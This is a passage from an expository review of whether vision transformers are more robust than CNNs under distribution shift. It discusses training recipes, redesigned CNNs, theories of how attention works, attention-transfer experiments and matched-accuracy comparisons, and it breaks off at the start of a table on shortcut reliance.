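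Accuracy on corrupted images also depends on clean accuracy. Three of the five most accurate networks on clean images are among the top five on ImageNet-C, which tests corrupted images. The light training recipe suited ViT badly, and ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the much smaller ResNet-50. That gap alone would usually put ViT-B/16 behind on corrupted images. It still scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

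Tang and colleagues' other experiments show how much the recipe held ViT back. They also trained ViT-B/16 with what they regarded as the best settings for a ViT, including Mixup and stronger augmentation. They report ImageNet-C as 100 minus mCE, although here too the values look like plain average accuracy:

| Network and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
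| ResNet-50, shared light recipe | 76.3% | 2.1% | 41.4 |
| ViT-B/16, shared light recipe | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.9 |
| ViT-B/16, recipe for ViTs | 75.1% | 6.5% | 41.5 |

With a suitable recipe, ViT-B/16 caught up with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, though its clean accuracy was still slightly lower. Adding dropout alone to the light recipe raised ViT-B/16 from 29.9 to 40.5 on ImageNet-C. A form of adversarial training also helped, even though it lowers the clean accuracy of CNNs. Mixing the ordinary images in each batch with an equal number of images altered to cause errors raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. ViT-B/16 had probably been overfitting its training images, since such different kinds of regularization helped it so much.

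More data had a similar effect. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.1% to 8.1% for ResNet-50, and from 3.8% to 23.1% for ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 gained 1.3 points and ViT-B/16 gained 20.3. Part of ViT's larger gain probably comes from catching up in clean accuracy rather than from greater robustness. Still, adding the same data to both networks turned ViT's 11.5-point deficit on ImageNet-C into a 7.5-point lead. The ranking of CNNs above transformers therefore applies to one light recipe and a small training set, and in Tang and colleagues' own results it changes when either one changes.

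### How far a recipe alone moves each family

Two studies of clean accuracy give a better idea of how much either family can gain from training. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept ResNet-50 unchanged and searched for the best way to train it. The standard PyTorch version scores 76.1%. Their longest recipe, A1 (600 epochs), raised this to 80.4% without extra data or larger test images. The standard ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers, scores 78.3%. Their shorter recipes, A2 (300 epochs) and A3 (100 epochs), reached 79.8% and 78.1%.

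The recipes combine RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix with LAMB, an optimizer derived from AdamW that works well with large batches. They also change the training objective. When Mixup or CutMix combines a dog and a car in one picture, the usual objective trains the network to divide its confidence between them. Wightman and colleagues instead treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that "dog" and "car" could both be fully correct.

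The ResNets in Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch comparison could have had clean accuracy more than a percentage point higher. With DeiT's recipe, their ResNet-50 reached 78.1% and their ResNet-101 reached 80.2%. With Wightman and colleagues' A2 recipe, these architectures reached 79.8% and 81.3% in the same number of epochs. It is unknown whether better training would also have raised the ResNets' effective robustness on ImageNet-A, since Wightman and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 instead.

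Better training improved ViTs even more. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) adapted the new ResNet-50 recipe for ViTs. It replaced RandAugment with a simpler scheme, 3-Augment, which turns each training image grey, inverts its bright tones or blurs it. It also used LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors. With ImageNet-1K alone and 384×384 images, DeiT's recipe had already raised the Base-sized model's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%, and the new recipe raised it to 85.0%. Apart from the small addition of LayerScale, the total gain of 7.1 points comes from changes to training.

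A recipe that helps one network may not help another. Of the four augmentation schemes in the study, 3-Augment gave ViT-B its highest accuracy (83.1%) but gave ResNet-50 its lowest (79.4%), though by only 0.3 points. The new recipe also lowered the accuracy of another transformer, Swin-B, from its published 83.5% to 82.2%. Touvron and colleagues had not tuned the settings for Swin, and they took the result as a reason to develop architecture and training together.

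Training length matters most for the comparison between families. Wightman and colleagues applied their three ResNet-50 recipes unchanged to other networks. With the 300-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 was 0.2 points more accurate than ViT-S, a network of DeiT-S's size and design. With the 100-epoch recipe, which also uses smaller training images, the gap was 4.3 points (78.1% against 73.8%). A short shared recipe can therefore create a large difference in clean accuracy between two architectures that are almost equal after longer training. This probably accounts for much of the CNNs' advantage in RobustART.

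### A shared recipe or the best recipe for each

Wightman and colleagues express the difficulty in a formula. A network's measured accuracy depends on its architecture A, its training procedure T and measurement noise N:

$$\text{accuracy}=f(A,T,N)$$

A shared recipe holds T fixed while A changes. This looks like a controlled experiment, but the best T for one architecture may be a poor choice for another. The alternative is to give each architecture its own best procedure,

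$$T^{\star}(A)=\arg\max_{T} f(A,T,N)$$

and compare the results. Nobody can search all possible recipes, however, so in practice this comparison also reflects how much effort researchers have put into each network. Touvron and colleagues attach that warning to their own results.

To demonstrate the problem, Wightman and colleagues tuned a 300-epoch recipe for DeiT-S as carefully as they had tuned A2 for ResNet-50. They called it T2 and trained both networks with both recipes:

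| Recipe | Test set | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | ImageNet (clean) | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | ImageNetV2 | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| T2, tuned for DeiT-S | ImageNet (clean) | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| T2, tuned for DeiT-S | ImageNetV2 | 67.9% | 69.2% |

On clean images, each network is more accurate than the other when both are trained with its own recipe. A comparison using only one of these recipes would therefore support a confident conclusion about which architecture is better, but switching to the other recipe would reverse it.

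DeiT-S scores higher on ImageNetV2 with both recipes, partly because it is also more accurate on ImageNet. Among Wightman and colleagues' ResNets, each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 1.2 extra points on ImageNetV2. After adjusting for this, DeiT-S leads by about 0.6 points when both networks use A2 and has no lead when both use T2. When each uses its own recipe, the lead is about 0.7 points.

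Chance could account for much of this. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with A2 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 ranged from 67.4% to 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of at least 0.3 points, so a lead of 0.7 points is suggestive at most.

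The A1 recipe allows another comparison at matched clean accuracy. ResNet-50 and ViT-B both score 80.4% on clean images with it, and ViT-B scores higher on ImageNetV2 (69.4% against 68.7%). But EfficientNet-B2, also a CNN, has the same clean accuracy and scores 69.3% on ImageNetV2, so the gap between the two CNNs (0.6 points) is larger than the gap between ViT-B and EfficientNet-B2 (0.1 points).

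Comparing the best available version of each architecture gives much the same result. Touvron and colleagues report 83.8% clean accuracy for both their ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, and 73.6% and 73.4% respectively on ImageNetV2. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the ImageNetV2 gap widens to 76.5% for ViT-B against 75.6% for ConvNeXt-B, although their clean accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Attention is unlikely to explain that gap, because Swin-B also uses attention and scores lower than ConvNeXt-B. In a shorter pretraining run, ViT-B matched Swin-B's clean accuracy of 85.2% and scored 1.5 points higher on ImageNetV2.

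The training recipe may be responsible for some of ViT-B's lead. In models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the combination of gentler cropping, LayerScale and 3-Augment raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 0.6 points and its ImageNetV2 accuracy by 1.4. ViT-L gained 0.8 and 1.9 points. Both ImageNetV2 gains are about twice what the ResNet trend would predict. Miller and colleagues had found that training choices move models along the line relating clean and shifted accuracy, not off it. These exceptions are small, but they are as large as the differences between ResNet-50 and the transformers on the same test.

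The best recipe also depends on the goal. Wightman and colleagues optimized clean accuracy, while Bai and colleagues chose their "best" ResNet-50 for its results under shift, even though it had the lowest clean accuracy of all the versions they trained. A sounder design would train each architecture with several good recipes and compare accuracy under shift between models with the same clean accuracy. None of these studies does that on a wide range of natural shifts. Bai's team and Tang's team both omitted ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The best evidence for a transformer advantage with controlled training is a lead of a few points on ImageNet-A, while the lead on ImageNetV2 is less than a point.

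*CNS-Bench*, the 2025 benchmark with gradually increasing shifts, confirms that the training recipe can decide which family is more robust. Among networks trained on the same data, ConvNeXt was more robust than a baseline ViT of similar size. It was less robust than a ViT trained with the DeiT III recipe, even though it had higher clean accuracy. The benchmark uses generated images, so the result may not hold for natural photographs.

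Researchers still rarely train both families on the same schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026), a study of optimizers, omits Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment so that augmentation does not obscure the optimizer's effect. But it trains ViT-S/16 for 300 epochs and ResNet-50 for 120, with a different training objective for each. That is reasonable for comparing optimizers within one architecture, but using the results to compare the two architectures would again confound architecture with recipe.

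## Is self-attention the cause of the remaining gap?

Bai and colleagues matched the training recipes and credited attention with the lead their transformers kept. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Zeyu Wang and three colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, gave CNNs the parts other than attention that distinguish DeiT from a ResNet.

### The gap before any redesign

Wang's team used the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe to train networks that need about as much compute as DeiT-S. ResNet-50 reached lower clean accuracy than DeiT-S, so they first built stronger CNNs from depthwise convolutions.

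In an ordinary convolution, each filter takes input from all the channels of the previous layer, where a channel is the grid of outputs from one filter. A depthwise filter takes input from only one channel, and separate 1×1 convolutions then combine the channels. With 384 channels, an ordinary 3×3 layer has about 1.3 million weights and a depthwise one has 3,456. The team used this reduction to make the layers wider.

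| Network | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% | 42.8 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 39.2% | 27.7% | 51.2 | 9.9% |
| Depthwise ResNet | 79.7% | 41.3% | 29.1% | 50.1 | 10.6% |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 44.7% | 32.0% | 37.9 | 19.6% |
| ResNet-200 | 81.7% | 45.1% | 34.5% | 42.2 | 13.8% |

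The ImageNet-C figures are again probably plain error rates, not mCE.

The depthwise ResNet and DeiT-S have almost the same clean accuracy, so their scores under shift can be compared directly. They tie on ImageNet-Sketch and differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet-R. On the two synthetic sets, the ResNet trails DeiT-S by 7.3 and 5.6 points. The team tried three other arrangements of the depthwise block. All four CNNs matched or beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R, two beat it and a third tied. The team still described the CNNs at this stage as "significantly less robust", which is true only on the synthetic sets.

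The pattern is the same for ResNet-200 and DeiT-B. ResNet-200 is slightly ahead on renditions, 2.5 points ahead on sketches, and well behind on both synthetic sets. This comparison is weaker evidence because the team switched to ConvNeXt-B's recipe for its own CNNs at this scale and did not say how ResNet-200 was trained.

On these two natural sets, then, there was no gap for attention to explain once the CNN was as accurate as the transformer.

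### Large patches

A ResNet's stem applies a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This turns a 224×224 image into a 56×56 grid. A ViT with 16-pixel patches reaches a 14×14 grid in one step. Wang's team gave the four CNNs ViT-style patchify stems with patches of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and removed some of the later downsampling so that every network still ended with a 7×7 grid.

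Patch size mattered more than whether the image was cut into patches. Patches of 4 pixels, the size in Swin and ConvNeXt, slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R for all four CNNs. Patches of 8 pixels raised it by 1.0 to 2.1 points and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Patches of 16 pixels raised it by 1.3 to 3.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. They also reduced the error on ImageNet-C by 4 to 6 points.

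Effective robustness rose by more than the raw scores did because clean accuracy fell. Between ResNet-50 and the depthwise ResNet, each point of clean accuracy came with about 1.6 points on ImageNet-R. Switching to 16-pixel patches lowered the depthwise ResNet's clean accuracy by 1.2 points, so at that rate it should have lost about 1.9 points on ImageNet-R. It gained 3.5, so effective robustness rose by roughly 5 points. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from only two networks, but relative robustness is also positive. A design change alone had moved a CNN off the line, which had not happened with the CNNs in Taori and colleagues' testbed on ImageNetV2.

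It isn't clear why large patches help. Shrinking the image early may leave the network fewer layers in which to analyse fine texture. To test shrinking the image more gradually, the team replaced the patches with a stem of four 3×3 convolutions, each moving two pixels at a time. This stem preserved more accuracy on clean images than the patches did and helped almost as much on Stylized-ImageNet, but it helped less on the renditions in ImageNet-R. In one variant, ImageNet-R accuracy was 41.9% with the original stem, 43.2% with the convolutional one and 44.7% with 16-pixel patches. Early shrinking therefore seems to account for most of the gain on stylized images but only part of the gain on renditions.

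### Large filters and fewer layers

To imitate self-attention's long range, the team enlarged the depthwise filters from 3×3 to as much as 13×13, which usually added only 0.3 GFLOPs. After a stem with 16-pixel patches, an 11×11 filter spans 176 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width. But unlike attention, it applies the same weights to every image.

Larger filters generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with little further gain at the largest sizes. Each block of these ResNets has three activation functions and three normalization layers, more than a transformer block has. The team's remaining change was to keep only one of each. The activation had to follow the convolution that increases the number of channels. In one variant, keeping one of the other activations instead cut clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

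The effects are easiest to follow in the variant whose block most resembles ConvNeXt's:

| Changes | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.7% | 42.9% | 30.8% | 47.9 | 12.9% |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 44.6% | 32.0% | 43.9 | 17.0% |
| Fewer layers | 80.5% | 47.2% | 33.1% | 45.0 | 14.3% |
| Fewer layers, 11×11 filters | 81.4% | 48.3% | 33.8% | 42.9 | 15.8% |
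| Fewer layers, 16-pixel patches | 79.1% | 48.0% | 33.8% | 41.5 | 18.6% |
| All three | 79.2% | 48.7% | 35.2% | 40.9 | 20.2% |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | 79.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% | 42.8 | 16.2% |

Removing layers helped most on renditions, raising accuracy by 4.3 points, of which the higher clean accuracy explains perhaps 1.3. Large patches helped most on stylized images. Adding large filters to the network with fewer layers raised accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images and 1.1 on renditions, so the filters may have improved accuracy in general rather than robustness in particular.

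Other studies found more benefit from large filters. In *The Counterattack of CNNs in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), CNNs pretrained without labels became steadily more robust as their filters grew to 15×15. Going from 9×9 to 15×15 improved robustness to shift even though clean accuracy fell slightly. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports that CNNs with very large filters match or beat ViT across six ImageNet robustness benchmarks, and concludes that robustness does not require self-attention.

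With all three changes, each of the four CNNs beat DeiT-S on all four test sets in the main comparison. The variant in the table leads DeiT-S by 6.8 points on renditions and 6.1 on sketches, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. Chance doesn't plausibly explain these leads, since the standard deviation across three training runs of this variant was only 0.1 points on both sets.

The team did not test on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so the gains may be limited to pictures with unusual textures, as they were for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

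### ImageNet-A is the exception

An appendix to *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports a result less favourable to CNNs. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S scores 19.9% and the four redesigned CNNs score 11.8% to 14.0%. The best of them has 79.9% clean accuracy, practically the same as DeiT-S, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain its 5.9-point deficit.

Raising the input size from 224×224 to 320×320 pixels narrowed that deficit to 2.4 points. The team suggested that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small, so the loss of detail would reduce accuracy more. But DeiT-S also uses 16-pixel patches, so patch size alone can't explain why it did better at 224×224. The redesigned networks are still ResNets in many respects, so the way ImageNet-A's images were selected may also put them at a disadvantage.

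Wang's team showed that CNNs without attention can surpass a transformer on renditions, sketches and synthetic shifts. But their redesigned CNNs did not catch up with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, the only natural test set Bai and colleagues used, so they did not remove the transformer's advantage under natural shift that Bai and colleagues had measured.

### Distillation, repeated

Wang's team also repeated Bai and colleagues' distillation test, with DeiT-S as the teacher of both their original and their redesigned CNNs:

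| Student | ImageNet-R, no teacher | ImageNet-R, taught by DeiT-S | ImageNet-C error, no teacher | ImageNet-C error, taught by DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depthwise ResNet | 41.3% | 40.9% | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Same network, all three changes | 45.9% | 46.5% | 42.3 | 41.2 |

The redesigned student was already more robust than its teacher, DeiT-S, before distillation. Distillation added little robustness to either student, so Bai and colleagues were probably right that architecture matters more than training targets. But their conclusion that attention is responsible does not follow, because the redesigned network gained its robustness without attention.

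Robustness may also fail to transfer because the teacher and student are poorly matched. In *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023), ResNet-50s taught by Swin-T and ViT-S lost accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and students of modern CNNs were consistently more robust than students of transformers. Students also gained more robustness from SLaK-T, a CNN with very large filters, than from ConvNeXt, even though SLaK-T was itself less robust. A student's gains are therefore weak evidence about where the teacher's robustness comes from.

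The new results also suggest another explanation for why Bai and colleagues' hybrid, which put convolutional stages in front of transformer blocks, lost most of DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A. Those stages replaced both the patchify stem and the early attention layers, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two changes.

Architecture is still relevant. All three changes came from transformers, and anyone who adopted a ViT in 2021 got them together with attention. They also got position information, which Mannes (2026) studied in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* by training ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes with and without it. In synthetic tests, the models without it lost a larger share of their accuracy under blur and heavy JPEG compression, and shuffling the patches throughout training, so that the position signals no longer matched real places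 in the image, also greatly reduced robustness.

### Attention as a filter for fine detail

The best-developed argument that attention itself improves robustness is about spatial frequency. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes attention as a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes across an image and weakens rapid ones. Convolutions tend to do the opposite.

The difference comes from the weights. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so each output is an average. If a row of values alternates between 10 and 20, averaging each value with its neighbours using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 15 everywhere, which removes the fine pattern. A convolution can have negative weights. Weights of −1, 2 and −1 make the same row alternate between −20 and 20, a swing four times as large.

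Park and Kim found this tendency in trained networks, where a ViT's attention layers usually reduced the high-frequency part of the signal, although the earliest ones increased it. When they added noise of different frequencies to test images, high-frequency noise harmed ResNet most and low-frequency noise harmed ViT most. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) similarly found that CNNs lose more accuracy than ViTs when a filter removes fine detail from the test images.

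*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) adds theoretical support. It proves that more attention heads or shortcut connections slow the loss of high-frequency detail, but that attention remains a low-pass filter even with them. It treats this as a defect because it makes patches in very deep ViTs hard to tell apart.

The filter account plausibly explains why transformers resist noise, but it explains much less about natural shifts. Line drawings consist largely of sharp edges, which are high-frequency, so a network that smooths its input should not automatically do better on sketches. Park and Kim's other robustness tests used CIFAR-100-C, a set of small pictures with synthetic corruptions. They also point out that a fixed 2×2 blur inside a CNN improves accuracy and robustness, so if smoothing is what helps, a CNN can do it without attention.

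Park and Kim also contradict the popular explanation that transformers benefit from combining distant parts of an image. When they restricted each patch's attention to a 5×5 neighbourhood on CIFAR-100, the network did better than with attention across the full 8×8 grid. They concluded that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, not because of its range.

### Attention as grouping

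In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) propose a different mechanism. They noticed that the patch vectors in a ViT's middle layers form clusters that roughly follow the objects in the picture. When they fed the network pure noise, the noise shrank over the layers where the clusters formed, and it shrank less in a ResNet-50.

Their explanation uses the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is useful. If X is the noisy input, X′ the clean signal and Z the network's features, the aim is to choose features that minimize

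$$I(X,Z)-I(Z,X')$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes features that store every detail of the noisy input. The second rewards features that reveal the clean signal. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions including Gaussian noise, one step of solving this problem has the same form as a self-attention layer. Each layer then works like a round of soft clustering: similar patches are averaged together, and their individual noise partly cancels.

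The proof shows that attention can work this way, but not that it explains the robustness of trained networks. For evidence on trained networks, Zhou and colleagues compared a ViT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's recipe, with a module added to the ResNet to reweight its channels. Clean accuracy was similar, at 79.9% for the ViT and 80.2% for the ResNet, but accuracy on ImageNet-C was 58.0% for the ViT and 52.1% for the ResNet.

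That is a real difference at nearly equal clean accuracy, but this ResNet had neither a patchify stem nor large filters. The redesigned CNNs from Zeyu Wang's team, which don't use attention, match Zhou and colleagues' ViT. Their ImageNet-C errors are 40.9 to 42.3, or accuracies of about 58% to 59%.

Zhou and colleagues also built a new family of transformers, FAN, that applies attention to channels as well as patches. On natural shifts, its advantage over a modern CNN is small. FAN-B-ViT scores 35.4% on ImageNet-A and 51.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.7% and 51.3% for ConvNeXt-B. Their clean accuracy is also similar, at 83.6% and 83.8%, though FAN-B-ViT has fewer parameters (54 million against 89 million).

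The grouping account conflicts with Park and Kim's on whether a wider attention range helps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin is less robust than DeiT because its small windows prevent grouping across the whole image, whereas Park and Kim found that a narrower range helped. Both accounts fit some results on synthetic shifts, but neither has been tested much on natural ones.

### Copying attention from one transformer to another

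A more direct approach is to change a network's attention and see whether its robustness changes too. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) started with a ViT-L pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. They then trained a new ViT-L from random weights to classify ImageNet pictures while imitating the pretrained network's attention weights and learning everything else itself.

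| Training | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 83.0% | 72.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| Copied attention only | 85.7% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 85.7% | 76.4% | 59.6% | 45.2% | 56.5% |

Good attention patterns clearly help a ViT learn. But higher clean accuracy would explain most of the gain on ImageNetV2 if accuracy there rises 1.2 points for each point of clean accuracy, as it does for Wightman and colleagues' ResNets. At equal clean accuracy, the student with copied attention scores 0.5 to 2.8 points lower than the fine-tuned network on all four sets. Li and colleagues concluded that some of the robustness comes from the pretrained features (what the network computes about each patch) rather than from how the network combines patches.

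*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, by Jesse Ponnock, followed this up in August 2026 with a smaller network, ViT-S, and 100 ImageNet classes. Ponnock trained three networks from scratch, three by fine-tuning and three with copied attention, and measured how much of its clean accuracy each kept on the same four natural test sets. The copying worked almost perfectly, since by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of weights, the networks with copied attention were 97 times closer to the teacher's attention than the fine-tuned networks were.

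Even so, the students were less robust than the fine-tuned networks when training stopped under a rule that monitored clean accuracy. Ponnock then retrained them for the full 300 epochs:

| Run | Stopped at epoch | Student's clean accuracy at the stop | Robustness gap at the stop | Clean accuracy after 300 epochs | Gap after 300 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 145 | 82.5% | 5.8 points | 88.5% | 0.4 points |
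| 2 | 220 | 86.1% | 3.2 points | 87.9% | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 290 | 88.0% | 1.8 points | 88.3% | 1.1 points |

The gap nearly closed while the students' attention patterns stayed practically the same, so changes in attention can't have closed it. Part of the narrowing comes from the measure, because the share of accuracy kept tends to rise with clean accuracy. Comparisons at equal clean accuracy late in training avoid this problem, and the gaps there are also within half a point of zero.

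Ponnock also altered the attention by adding a penalty that discouraged different patches from attending to the same places, and tested it at four strengths. The strongest penalty changed this overlap by about half the difference between the students and the fine-tuned networks. At matched clean accuracy, robustness changed by an average of −0.3, +0.8, +0.2 and 0.0 points from the weakest penalty to the strongest, with no trend.

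This is evidence against the idea that better-looking attention makes a ViT more robust, but it only weakly suggests that attention has no effect. With three runs per setting, the 95% intervals extend at least 2.6 points either way, which is often more than the differences at issue between transformers and CNNs. The penalty also changed only one property of attention, in one direction. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that copying attention helps with some teachers, such as DeiT, and hurts with others, such as DINOv2, on both ordinary and shifted images. All these experiments compare one ViT with another, so they can't show what would happen if convolution replaced attention.

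### Exchanging convolution for attention

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that comparison. Its ConvFormer is laid out like a transformer but uses 7×7 depthwise convolutions instead of self-attention to combine information across the image. CAFormer is the same network with self-attention in the last two of its four stages. Both were trained for 300 epochs with nearly the same recipe, though CAFormer used a different optimizer.

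At the same size, CAFormer is more accurate on clean images, so a fair test of robustness has to pair it with a larger ConvFormer. This table gives CAFormer's accuracy minus ConvFormer's, in percentage points, for pairs with similar clean accuracy:

| Pretraining data and image size | Pair | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, 224×224 | CAFormer-S36, ConvFormer-M36 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
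| None, 384×384 | CAFormer-S36, ConvFormer-B36 | 0.0 | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224×224 | CAFormer-S36, ConvFormer-M36 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384×384 | CAFormer-S36, ConvFormer-M36 | 0.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

When trained only on ImageNet-1K, the networks with attention score higher on all three natural sets, including by 3.3 points on ImageNet-A at the standard image size. The way ImageNet-A was selected is less likely to explain this lead than it is to explain DeiT-S's lead over ResNets, because ConvFormer is not a ResNet. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the lead disappears at 224×224, and results are mixed at 384×384. The networks in each pair differ in size, and each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

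Yu and colleagues also trained a version with no attention that uses convolution only in the layers that shrink the grid between stages, not inside its blocks. It still reached 80.4% clean accuracy with 73 million parameters, so much of what is credited to attention evidently comes from the rest of the transformer's design. For robustness to natural shifts, their matched pairs suggest that attention adds at most a few points, and that the gain depends on the training data and image size.

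## Do modern CNNs and transformers differ at equal accuracy?

Most people who need an image classifier choose between finished networks, each trained with a recipe its developers tuned for it, rather than between attention and convolution within one design. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021) examined such networks in the workshop paper *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* and found that some CNNs were competitive under shift when their pretraining and fine-tuning resembled those of transformers. They suggested that researchers study how training and architecture interact rather than attribute robustness to intrinsic properties of transformers.

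In 2022, Pinto and colleagues compared nine CNNs (six BiTs and three of the more modern ConvNeXts) with four transformers (two ViTs and two Swins). All were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

### Matched pairs on four natural test sets

This table pairs transformers and CNNs from that study that have similar clean accuracy, using the preprocessing that timm recommends for each network. The last four columns give the transformer's accuracy minus the CNN's, in percentage points:

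| Pretraining data | Transformer, CNN | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-21K | Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L | 86.0%, 86.3% | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L (both at 384×384) | 87.0%, 87.1% | −0.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B (both at 384×384) | 86.3%, 86.5% | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
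| ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16, BiT-R152x2 | 84.3%, 84.2% | +0.7 | −6.6 | +10.7 | +9.3 |
| None | Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B | 83.1%, 83.7% | −1.6 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, Swin and ConvNeXt score almost the same on these tests. Swin-L leads by 0.7 points on ImageNet-A, but sampling error alone is about 0.6 points for a single score near 58%, so that lead is weak evidence of a real difference. ConvNeXt's small lead on ImageNet-Sketch appears in all three pretrained pairs and may be real, though its slightly higher clean accuracy explains part of it.

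ViT-L/16 and BiT-R152x2 differ much more. BiT is ahead on ImageNet-A, where its larger input images help, but ViT is far ahead on ImageNet-R (61.8% to 51.0%) and ImageNet-Sketch (46.2% to 37.0%). ConvNeXt, which is also a CNN, is far ahead of BiT on those two sets as well. No ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K has a clean accuracy as low as 84.3%, but extending the trend from ConvNeXt-L through ConvNeXt-B down to that level gives about 59% on ImageNet-R and 46% on ImageNet-Sketch, much closer to ViT's scores than to BiT's. This suggests that most of ViT's lead reflects BiT's weakness on these sets rather than a general weakness of CNNs, though the estimate is rough because it rests on two networks.

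Two networks from the same family can also differ more than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L do. BiT-R152x4 is only 0.3 points more accurate than BiT-R152x2 on clean images, but scores 3.0 points higher on ImageNet-R, 4.2 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.6 higher on ImageNet-A. Among the transformers, Swin-B is 0.5 points more accurate than ViT-L/16 on clean images and 3.5 points better on ImageNet-A, but 1.9 points worse on ImageNet-R.

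Without ImageNet-21K pretraining, ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by 4.5 points on renditions and 5.7 on sketches. It is also 0.65 points more accurate on clean images, which would account for roughly 3 points of the lead on each set, judging by the gains from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L. The remaining lead is small and conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues, whose networks with attention did slightly better than their convolutional counterparts when trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Pinto and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion about the two families from so few networks.

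They also re-examined ImageNet-O, which contains objects from unfamiliar classes and on which Paul and Chen had reported an advantage for ViTs. A common score, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many familiar and unfamiliar images the test contains and on which kind counts as the target. ViT-L/16 scores 64.6 and BiT-R50x1 scores 23.3 when unfamiliar images are the target, but the same outputs score 97.9 and 90.2 when familiar images are the target.

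Pinto and colleagues preferred a measure that avoids this problem: the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. By that measure, ViT-L/16 scores 90.6% and ConvNeXt-XL 90.0%, while BiT-R50x1 still scores much lower, at 65.2%.

### Reliance on shortcuts

Transformers would have a more general advantage if attention kept them from relying on shortcuts, which are cues that work on the training images but fail elsewhere. Pinto and colleagues tested for three kinds of shortcut.

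Each image in the simplicity test joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. During training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. The researchers then randomized one half at a time. If accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, the network was relying on that half.

The other two tests are the background gap on ImageNet-9 and the pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes.

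| Network | Accuracy with random digits | Accuracy with random photographs | Background gap | Shape named |
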